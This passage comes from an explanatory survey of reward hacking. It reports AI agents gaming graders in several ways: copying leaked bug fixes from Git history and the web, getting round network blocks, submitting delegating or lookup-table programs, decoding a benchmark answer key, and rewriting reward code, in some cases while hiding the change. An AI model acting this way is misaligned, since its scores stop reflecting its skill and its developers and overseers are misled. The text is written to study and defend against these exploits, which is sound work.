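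A judge that gave every answer the same score would also pass that test, so a second test is needed that keeps style fixed and changes substance. For *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers that differ in this way. For the legal and compliance questions, two attorneys wrote or revised good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to contain a single flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flaws include fake authority, missing reasoning steps, and missing caveats that the answer needed.

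Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but these averages hide some severe failures. One 3-billion-parameter model with an overall score of 74% preferred the good answer in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed version had lost its caveats.

Liu and colleagues then edited the models without retraining them. In these models, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal representation, $r = w^\top h$. For each kind of flaw, the researchers took the pairs that had fooled the model and calculated the average change in $h$ from the good answer to the flawed one. These changes define a set of directions, and the edit removes the part of $w$ that points along them:

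$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

$P$ is the projection onto those directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 15 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. On the other flaws, five models improved and three got slightly worse. The method needs examples of a flaw before it can remove the corresponding direction, so it can quickly repair a known route but can't discover new ones.

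### Closing one path and widening another

A designer can remove one bias and still make the trained model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the shift.

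For example, suppose a reward model gives 6 points to plain, correct answers, 8 to padded ones and 7 to short, overconfident ones, while their true values are 6, 5 and 3 (all numbers are invented). Training produces padded answers. The designer then subtracts 3 points for padding, reducing the score of padded answers to 5. Training now produces overconfident answers, and the true value falls from 5 to 3. If the designer's test set contains only plain and padded answers, the corrected reward model ranks every pair correctly.

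Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a score on a fixed set of test answers can't show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. The tester has to look at the answers a policy produces after optimising against the corrected reward, and track several features at once. They recommend using at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it.

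Yang and colleagues' maths experiment comes closer to this standard than a ranking benchmark does, because it measures correct answers after training. That measurement also exposed InfoRM's failure.

### A puzzle generator and its labeller

A judge that reads the author's description of the work may grade the description instead of the work. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues that used one language model to write Python puzzles and another to label the programming skills each puzzle required. The labels determined each puzzle's place in an archive meant to hold puzzles for every combination of ten skills.

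In one experiment, the archive started with only three puzzles. The generator began to put comments at the top of its code saying that the puzzle needed skills such as tree traversal and string manipulation, when the code was a simple, unrelated script. The labeller copied the skills from the comments, so most of the archive filled up and the system seemed to be producing a wide variety of sophisticated puzzles. The generator got credit for its descriptions alone, as with the invented accuracy scores in Thaman's benchmark.

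This case counts as a missing link. The designers gave the generator a list of target skills and asked the labeller to work out the skills from the code. They apparently did not expect the list to get from the prompt to the label through a comment, without affecting the puzzle.

Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the labeller only the Python solution, without the generator's comments. Relabelling a sample of puzzles with the comments removed would have tested for the problem beforehand, since changed labels would show that the labeller was relying on the comments. Variable and function names can mislead the labeller too, so a careful test would also replace a name such as `traverse_tree` with something neutral.

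### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Rainbow Teaming looked for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, so that developers could fix the weaknesses. An evolutionary search repeatedly altered prompts and kept the most successful ones. Each prompt's score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe.

Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search fooled the classifier as well as the target model. The altered prompts were so unlike the classifier's training data that it began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring them one at a time. Samvelyan reports, without giving figures, that this judge was harder to fool.

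A search can accumulate a judge's errors even when the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 altered prompts work, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses as unsafe. It will produce about 100 false successes, ten times as many as the real ones. The search then builds new prompts from both, and the false successes may be easier to reproduce.

The team intended a prompt to affect the score only by changing the target model's response. Samvelyan calls the result surprising, which suggests the team had not considered that a prompt's odd wording could make the classifier err, so this is probably a missing link. It would be a misjudged route if they had known that unusual prompts could confuse the classifier but expected this to be rare. They could have tested for the problem by pairing a plainly harmless response with many of the altered prompts and checking whether its score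 changed, or, more simply, by reading a few of the highest-scoring responses.

### Every story ends in a wedding

While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team accidentally trained a language model for too long against a reward model that scored positive sentiment. According to Dharna and colleagues, the model steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

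Christiano's explanation is that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Even a modest difference in score can have this effect. Training usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

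If a wedding scores 1 point more than another happy ending, training multiplies its relative odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that originally wrote one wedding for every thousand other endings would write about 22 weddings for each ending of another kind.

This is a misjudged route. The team wanted happy events such as weddings to raise the score, but underestimated how strongly the model would favour a single one of them. Comparing pairs of texts that differ only in style would not have revealed the problem, because the reward model was responding to content.

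A page of sample stories would have revealed it at once. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) describes another over-trained model whose problem would have been just as quick to spot from samples. OpenAI had trained it to summarise posts, and it put nearly every summary into the same template, including misspellings such as "postponees". But repetition alone doesn't prove that a model has exploited a learned reward. Janus had blamed training on human feedback for similar habits in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, then learned that OpenAI probably hadn't trained that model by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

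A more specific test is to paste one stock paragraph about a wedding onto the end of many unrelated stories and score them with the reward model. If the scores rise for almost every story, a policy that ends its stories this way will also score higher.

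## Leaked answers and ready-made solutions

A grader that measures correctly can still reward the wrong behaviour if the agent can see something the designer meant to hide. On the causal diagram, the fault is an extra information link into the agent's decision, like the one from the stray list of diamond positions. The link may come from the answer itself or from a sign that a test is under way.

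Claus Wilke and colleagues (2001) studied how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, cope with high mutation rates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes, reports that one of the researchers, Charles Ofria, wanted to stop the organisms from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off, but then began to rise again.

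Ofria had been supplying the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. The measurement was accurate, since the organisms did not replicate during the test. This case is classed as a missing link because Ofria knew about the inputs but had apparently not realised that an organism could use them to distinguish the test from the main environment.

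Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment, so organisms could no longer use the inputs to recognize the test. Replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along each lineage as the organisms ran, and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

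### How a fix survives in a repository

Language-model agents more often exploit a link from the answer itself. Many known leaks are in software repair, where designers build tasks from bugs that were already fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A designer picks a bug report from a public code repository and the change that fixed the bug, then resets the repository to the base commit, a saved state from before the fix. The agent receives this older code and the report. Its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone.

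Git, the version-control program that manages these repositories, stores every commit as an object and keeps named pointers, such as branches, to some of them. Resetting a repository to an earlier commit moves a pointer but doesn't delete the later commits. The commit that contains the fix stays on disk until Git deletes objects that no pointer leads to, and by default Git keeps recent ones. An agent can list the later commits, find the one whose message matches the bug report, and copy its changes. The hidden tests then pass because the copied fix is correct.

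Reports from three training projects show other places where a ready-made fix can remain. Zarov and colleagues checked public sets of training tasks as part of their Avalon-M1 audits. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four kinds of task at once, including CodeWorld, in which the agent writes a missing feature. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company trained its own models.

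| Where the solution survives | How an agent gets it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits | search the full history (SWE-Gym and OpenSWE tasks) | Zarov and colleagues |
| The main branch | read the finished code there (519 of 2,698 MiMo tasks) | Zarov and colleagues |
| An uncommitted change that inserted the bug | tell Git to restore the original file (SWE-smith tasks) | Zarov and colleagues |
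| Build folders, package archives and caches | copy the finished code into place | Zhang and colleagues |
| A newer release of the same package | install it and read its source | *MiMo-V2.6* |
| The project's website or bug tracker | download the corrected file or read the discussion | *MiMo-V2.6* |

To check that a task works, designers often build the project with the correct solution applied. The build can leave behind compiled files, logs and cached copies, which are easy to overlook. Xiaomi's team removes these, including caches outside the repository, but has to keep the third-party packages that the agent needs to rebuild the project offline.

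Whoever first built tasks this way probably had a missing link between later commits and the agent's decision. They knew that the repository's history contained the fix, but apparently did not connect that history to what the agent would do. Gui's references show that by 2025 people had publicly reported agents reading future commits on SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind. A designer who cleans the history today knows about that route, but may still leave a package manager's cache out of the diagram, which would make the cache a missing variable.

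### Answers in the feedback

Leaks through files, history or the network affected 14 of Avalon-M1's environments, while 60 gave the agent some form of the reference answer directly, in feedback on failed attempts, in data attached to a tool's output, or in error messages that the designers displayed so that agents could try again. In SWE-rebench V2, another set of repair tasks, every failed submission showed the agent the name of each hidden test and whether it had passed.

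Zarov and colleagues now return only correctness, scores and counts. An agent that can submit as often as it likes can still work out the answers from a count alone. With 20 yes-or-no questions, it can submit any set of answers, then change one at a time and see whether the count goes up or down, which reveals all 20 answers in at most 21 submissions. Designers therefore also need to limit graded attempts, and 48 of the environments adopted a software update that stops repeat submissions from being graded.

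### What a fetched fix is worth

After cleaning the Git history of the OpenSWE tasks, Zarov and colleagues audited 66 sessions and found that 24 had fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. This does not mean that fetching raised the score by 0.53, because the agents themselves determined which sessions fetched. Let $F=1$ for the sessions that fetched, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the scores a session would get with and without fetching. Then

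$$\underbrace{0.58-0.05}_{\text{observed gap}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_1-Y_0\mid F=1]}_{\text{effect of fetching}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_0\mid F=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y_0\mid F=0]}_{\text{difference without any fetching}}.$$

The 24 sessions that fetched code averaged 0.58. Fetching raised that average by 0.53 if they would have averaged 0.05 without the code, but by only 0.28 if they would have averaged 0.30. The gap between these sessions and the others may overestimate the effect, because the agents that fetched code may have been more persistent and would have done better anyway. It may instead underestimate the effect if agents fetch more often when a task is hard. Measuring the effect requires rerunning the same tasks with access to the code blocked.

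Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a rerun of this kind at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. A model acting as auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor then replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked network access except for package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

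Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the audit alone would suggest. If 63% of its successes relied on a retrieved fix, those successes made up about 55 percentage points of its score (0.63 × 87.1), but closing the routes removed only 14. Opus could evidently solve most of those problems without looking up the fix, even though it usually looked it up when it could.

Cursor closed both routes at once, so its result doesn't show how much the history and the web each contributed. Blocking the network also cuts an agent off from ordinary documentation, so some of the 14 points may have been lost because honest work became harder. Fetching probably made a larger difference in the OpenSWE sessions, since the agents that didn't fetch solved almost nothing.

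### Taking the fix and looking for it

In one early training run, Zhang and colleagues found that 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts exploited a leaked implementation, as did 42.84% of attempts with a positive reward. At most 29% of attempts (12.33 / 42.84) therefore earned a positive reward, and at most 16% did so without exploiting the leak.

The second percentage matters more for training, because training reinforces rewarded attempts. Zhang and colleagues give the agent eight attempts at each task and compare each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose a task is too hard for the agent, but in one attempt it finds a leaked copy and earns 1. That attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, while each honest failure gets 0 − 1/7 ≈ −0.14, so training on this task encourages only copying.

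Their method of choosing tasks could amplify the effect, because a single success from a leak would move a task out of the unsolved pool and into the pool where training concentrates. The method favors tasks that the agent solves occasionally. In a later experiment, 2,559 feature-writing tasks started unsolved and shared a quarter of the attempts, while 537 that the agent had solved at least once shared the rest. A task in the smaller pool therefore got about 14 times as many attempts on average.

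Xiaomi's team reports a much lower rate, with confirmed hacks below 2% of attempts throughout training. The team had already cleaned its environments, cut off network access, and added training examples in which the model notices it is reasoning towards a shortcut and corrects itself. It also gave zero reward to any attempt that a grading agent confirmed had relied on a leaked or outside answer.

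This low rate is hard to reconcile with Zarov and colleagues' finding that about a fifth of MiMo coding tasks had the finished code on the main branch. According to the title of a post by the evaluation company Vals AI, which Gui cites, two-thirds of MiMo-V2.6 tasks leak. Xiaomi's team kept running a "hack agent" to look for exploits until it could find none. Either the released tasks differ from the ones that passed this check, or the check missed a fairly obvious leak.

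Gui's experiment measured models' attempts to find leaked answers where none existed. It used 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, in a sandbox with no network and no later commits. Eight models from Chinese developers, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, tried each task three times. Nearly every model searched for the fix. They typically started searching after honest work had stalled, looking first for later commits, then in Git's internal storage, and then on the rest of the disk. At least one model searched on every task except two trivial ones, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice.

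In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a timing bug in the Linux kernel. It reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at the base commit and that the fix might still be present. It looked for unreferenced commits, tried to reach the kernel's website and searched the disk for a second copy of the source, then settled on a plan of its own.

MiMo-V2.6-Flash also searched on several of Gui's tasks and tried to get around the blocked network. This is compatible with a confirmed hack rate below 2% in training, because an agent that searches and finds nothing has not relied on a leaked answer. A low rate of confirmed hacks in a clean environment is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped looking for leaked answers.

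Gui thinks models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues' figures show how this could have happened, but Gui did not compare models trained with and without leaks. Models may also have learned the habit from human programmers, who often look for existing fixes. The count of attempts is probably somewhat high because Gui's most severe category includes listing the system's installed libraries.

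Opus 4.8 made no suspicious searches. It did run package queries on a build problem, but Gui accepts these as normal work. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking reported earlier, but Cursor's audit of the same model contradicts this. Three attempts at each of 20 tasks in a sealed sandbox are weak evidence of what a model does when it can get the fix with a single web request. Jain also notes that the frequency of hacking depends on the prompt. Instructions to keep working without stopping increased it.

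### "From scratch" programs that call other programs

Sometimes the leaked item is a program that already does the job. In several Avalon-M1 environments, agents had to write substantial software, such as a compiler or a database server, from scratch in a given language, and hidden tests graded the result. Zarov and colleagues fixed 15 environments that allowed delegation, in which the submitted program passes the work to existing software.

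The earliest case found was a version of the database server Redis, supposedly written in Rust, whose main function started a server written in Python. A Markdown parser in Go contained a copied and renamed library. One C compiler produced programs that called gcc, the standard compiler already on the machine. A reimplementation of Git handed its three-way merges to an existing tool called diff3.

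The Redis case is a misjudged route. The designers had foreseen that a submission might run other software and added a runtime sandbox to prevent it. But the sandbox program failed when run with administrator rights, and the grader then silently ran the submission with access to the whole file system. A copy of Python also remained on the machine, outside the folders where the system normally looks for programs. A test submission that tried to start Python would have revealed both mistakes.

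Zarov and colleagues now check submissions when they are built, because a sandbox can restrict what a program does while it runs but can't detect an interpreter compiled into it. For Rust, they ban the "unsafe" code that could make system calls without detection, reject programs that import functions for starting other programs, and inspect every linked library. They also remove Python from the machine, identifying it by the file's contents because an agent could rename it. OCaml has no equivalent ban on unsafe code, so they reject any OCaml build file that their parser can't fully parse. These checks can also block honest submissions.

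### A compiler made from a lookup table

In the C compiler environment, agents could read the public test programs but not the expected outputs. They also had gcc, because the environment needed it for the last stages of compilation. One agent ran gcc on every public program, recorded the outputs and submitted a program that looked them up in place of a compiler.

The designers had anticipated lookup tables. They graded each submission on altered copies of the programs, with different variable names and spacing. The agent got round this by storing each output under a fingerprint of the program, computed after replacing all names with a placeholder and removing comments and spaces. If $T$ is the designers' alteration and $h$ the fingerprint, the table keeps working as long as

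$$h(T(x)) = h(x).$$

For example, `int total = 5;` and `int x = 5;` have the same fingerprint. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, more than four times the best honest score of 289.

Zarov and colleagues then tried changing the code's symbols as well as its names, using alterations such as extra parentheses, constants written in a different form and statements that do nothing. The line `int x = (5);` no longer matches the stored fingerprint. The table's miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. This defence is only temporary, because a more elaborate fingerprint could ignore redundant parentheses too. Writing new test programs for each build is a complete defence, because the agent cannot have recorded outputs for programs that did not exist when it made the table.

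This is another route that the designers misjudged. They knew an agent could build a table and had a defence against it, but they overestimated how much their alterations would disrupt the table.

### BrowseComp

Some tests can't block web access because the task is to search the web. In BrowseComp, for example, an agent browses the web to answer obscure questions. Rogero describes a March 2026 investigation in which Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answer key online and decoded it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones, in independent runs.

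Ofria's organisms could recognise a test only by its unchanging inputs, whereas Claude worked out which benchmark it was taking and used that to find the answers. Somebody had encoded the answer key, so people had foreseen that an agent or its training data might come across it, but they had apparently not expected an agent to decode it during a test. This is therefore a misjudged route.

Anthropic corrected the model's scores for such leaks in its system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. An improved detection method flagged three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, the method flagged 11. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks blocked, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

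Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the multi-agent score by nearly 0.9 points instead of 0.24. As with Cursor's rerun, the model could often reach the answer without the leak, so the single-agent correction may be slightly too harsh. In either case the leaks hardly changed the overall result, but they are important evidence of what the model will do to get an answer.

### When closing one route opens another

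After OpenSWE's history was cleaned, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub instead. In SWE-rebench V2, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores. Zarov and colleagues could not disconnect every environment from the network because some tasks need to download packages. However, package registries can also supply the fix. For Go tasks, the public registry serves any later commit of the project, as well as copies of the project under other owners' names that contain the same code. The team had to block the addresses of the project and its copies before allowing access to the rest of the registry.

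A small calculation shows why closing one route may achieve little. Suppose an agent that looks for the fix in the history finds it 90% of the time, and one that looks online finds it 80% of the time. If the two chances are independent, an agent that tries both succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-0.9)(1-0.8)=0.98.$$

Cleaning the Git history removes the agent's more effective route to the answer, but its success rate falls only from 98% to 80% (both figures are invented). An auditor who looked only for suspicious Git commands would wrongly conclude that the problem had disappeared.

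Blocking particular commands is weaker than removing the answer, because an agent can often get the same information with a different command. According to Rogero, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes using both methods. The developers delete history after the base commit and intercept attempts to retrieve existing solutions, so the later history is gone even if the interception misses a command.

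Displacement can occur within a single attempt, as in Gui's sandbox, or during training as the agent learns what still earns reward. More thorough sealing would stop the first kind from succeeding, but the model would still spend time searching and might succeed in a less secure environment. Gui notes that on a developer's own computer, the same searches would reach other projects and stored passwords.

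### When looking something up is legitimate

Programmers often check whether a newer release has fixed a bug, and most users would be pleased if an agent did the same. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this, because they measure how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase. But if developers read a repair score as evidence that a model can fix new bugs, retrieved fixes make the score misleading. A model rewarded for retrieval during training also learns little that would help with a private codebase, where nobody has published the answer.

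A real engineer would have the history before the base commit and could learn from it why the code looks as it does. Xiaomi's team keeps that history, while Cursor removes all of it until scoring, which is safer but makes the task less realistic. Gui counts listing the full history as honest, even if later commits happen to appear, and objects only when the agent searches it for the fix. An auditor applying this distinction has to infer the agent's purpose from its reasoning and its next few commands.

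Researchers disagree about whether answers remembered from training count as leaks. Gui treats an agent that remembers the published fix from its training data as honest, because it had that knowledge before the task began. Zarov and colleagues list memory among the channels that leak. In their cricket-betting environment, agents won 61.8% of their bets, while a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%, which suggests that the agents remembered some results. In a catastrophe-insurance simulator, the team altered historical storms so that agents could not recognise the year. Both positions are reasonable, because Gui is judging the agent's conduct, while Zarov and colleagues are judging whether the reward measures skill, and winnings from remembered results are poor evidence that an agent can forecast.

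An agent that searches for an existing solution is disobeying if the prompt forbids it, as Xiaomi's does, but may have made a defensible guess about what the user wants if the prompt has no such rule. Gui cites audits in which naming the forbidden channels reduced such attempts, whereas disabling the network did not eliminate them.

### Listing what the agent can read

To find these routes in advance, a designer can list everything the agent can read and check whether each item contains the answer or could produce it. The list should cover files outside the project folder, caches, installed packages, version history, error messages, feedback and every permitted web address. It should also include tools that can compute the answer, since gcc supplied the outputs for the lookup table without containing them. Each item on the list needs its own node in the causal diagram.

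A script can do part of the check before the first run by searching every readable file and every possible feedback message for distinctive lines from the reference solution. It first has to unpack archives and Git's compressed storage, where agents have found fixes. Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers on a separate server and copy hidden tests into the sandbox only when grading begins, which leaves fewer places to search.

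New test cases will catch an agent that stored the answers to old ones, but not an agent that copied a bug fix, because the fix is correct and will pass any fair test, or one that submitted a compiler that secretly calls gcc. To catch a program that hands its work to an existing tool, the designer has to inspect how the submission was made. The surest way to prevent copied bug fixes is to use bugs whose solutions have never been public, which is one reason Cursor prefers to test its models on code from private repositories.

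## Changing the grader or the reward function

An agent that can write to the grader's files can change how the grader calculates the reward, whereas an agent that copies a leaked fix still has to pass the grader's tests. Zarov and colleagues found that, in one of Avalon-M1's environments, the program that ran the tests read the reward back from a file that the agent could replace with its own.

When an agent changes how its reward is calculated, Everitt and colleagues call it reward function tampering. It differs from covering a camera lens, which corrupts the calculation's input but leaves the calculation intact. Researchers described the problem and proposed remedies years before language-model agents could cause it, yet many graders still run in environments that agents can modify.

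### A reward function with changeable parameters

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, two tiles set the reward for each kind of object. Everitt and colleagues generalise this by giving the reward function parameters. The designer intends the parameters $\Theta^R_*$, while the function running at time $t$ has the parameters $\Theta^R_t$:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_t), \qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta^R_*).$$

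The agent receives $R_t$, but the user wants it to maximise $R^*_t$. The reward function's parameters at the next step depend on the current parameters and state. They also depend on the agent's action, because the agent may change the function, and on the intended parameters, because a user who notices a fault may correct it.

The user hopes that the running reward function will eventually match the intended one if the agent respects certain conditions. On the board, the agent must stay off the parameter tiles and must not bypass the user. Formally, these conditions are a set of permitted combinations of state and action, and an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking a condition. An agent that bypasses the user has therefore tampered with its reward function, even though it hasn't edited anything.

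This definition depends on which part of the environment the designer regards as the reward function. For example, a coding agent that rewrites a test file has tampered with the grader if the file is used to grade its work, but has done what it was asked if the task was to improve the tests.

### Judging plans by the current function

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. They call it current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums, and a current-function agent maximises the second:

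$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta^R_k).$$

Suppose the board's parameters are correct, at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and the agent can reach one of each. Delivering only the diamond earns 1. An ordinary agent can earn 2 by flipping the rock parameter to +1 and delivering both. A current-function agent scores that plan with the current parameters, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so it delivers only the diamond.

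The agent's goal still changes whenever the reward function does. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area for a while, then remove them after a correction. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. An agent can handle it in two ways.

A **TI-considering** agent predicts that it will later act on whatever reward function it has then. It can therefore gain by keeping its current function, so that its later actions serve its current goal. On the board, the initial parameters wrongly reward rocks. The agent stays away from the parameter tiles, but it also avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

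A **TI-ignoring** agent plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions. A later change to that function doesn't affect how it values its plans, so it has no reason to cause or prevent one. On the board, it doesn't detour around the user, so it receives the correction and then gathers diamonds.

Both results depend on assumptions about the causal diagram:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Which agent needs it |
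|---|---|---|
| The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | others can read the function, so the agent changes it to convince them that it will cooperate | both |
| The function carries no information about how the world will develop | the user's reaction to a change reveals something useful | TI-considering |
| Rewards depend on the state of the world, not on later versions of the function | the function rewards the agent for what its later parameters are | both |

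Under these assumptions, a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence the reward function is to preserve it, and a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it. The choice between them depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the function or about an agent that resists correction. If the initial reward function is likely to contain mistakes, the TI-ignoring agent seems better.

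Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. One kind treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact that it can't change, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. On the board, this agent visits the user as soon as possible. But the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. This kind of agent may also interrogate the user by force to get information.

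Another kind of agent uses the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. This agent doesn't need that specification, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

None of these designs helps if the intended function rewards the wrong thing. They also require an agent that plans by evaluating future states. In the language-model experiments below, the grader scores each finished attempt, and training reinforces any attempt that scored well, including one that changed the grader.

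### Approval of actions not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the training method so that the agent learns only from a supervisor's approval of individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks for approval of the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can either work or press a button. The supervisor rates working 1 and pressing 0, but pressing adds 10 to the next recorded rating. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, working earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so training reinforces pressing. Now suppose it gets feedback on a separately drawn action and presses the button half the time. The button then adds an average of 5 to the recorded rating of either action, so working still averages higher (1 + 5 = 6)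 than pressing (0 + 5 = 5).

To state this generally, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of the queried action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that tampering adds in the next state $s'$. The expected training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

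The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering. The terms separate only because the agent draws the queried action independently of the action it takes.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to a rating regardless of what the supervisor is rating. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If the button inflated only ratings of button-pressing, an agent that presses it with probability $p$ would record an average of $10p$ for pressing and 1 for working, so training would favour pressing whenever $p$ exceeded 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method can still work if the probability of choosing such an action is small enough at every step, which here means below 0.1.

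The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback, so an agent could change it by moving a block. An episode counted as tampering if the stored value differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
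| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards, which the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably comes from bumping into them. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came with the switch to approval. Approval agents look only one step ahead, so they tampered if they came across a block on the way to the apples but did not go looking for one.

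The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment tested the incentives but not whether people could supply such feedback. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent never took.

The detector ended 98% of the episodes of a tampering agent that it had not trained on. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Testing the detector on existing exploits had not revealed this weakness.

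### From flattery to reward code

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a language model that had learned mild forms of cheating would change its own reward. The researchers trained the model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. It began by echoing users' political views and later altered a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. They then placed it in an environment it had never trained in, where it had access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

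The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials, which puts its true rate below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. The difference is very unlikely to be chance. Further training for harmlessness did not significantly change the rate, while training away the flattery reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

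The researchers knew about this route because they had planted it. They had also told the model that it was in training and given it a private scratchpad. The 0.14% rate doesn't indicate how often current models would tamper with their reward, but the experiment showed that training can produce reward tampering even if tampering is never rewarded.

A year later, in 2025, METR reported much higher rates in models that had not gone through any such curriculum. OpenAI's o3 hacked about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which it could see the scoring code. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks in which it generally could not see that code, the rate was below 1%. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could see the code on RE-Bench. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the two sets also differ in other ways. For example, the goal on RE-Bench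 is to get the best possible score instead of to finish a piece of work. One of o3's methods was to replace the function that the scoring code used to read the time.

### Reading the tests and writing to them

An agent can use read access to its tests to learn what would pass, and write access to change what the tests require. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated these two kinds of access. It altered the tests in ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing one expected answer. A program that followed the instructions could not pass, so any agent that passed had cheated.

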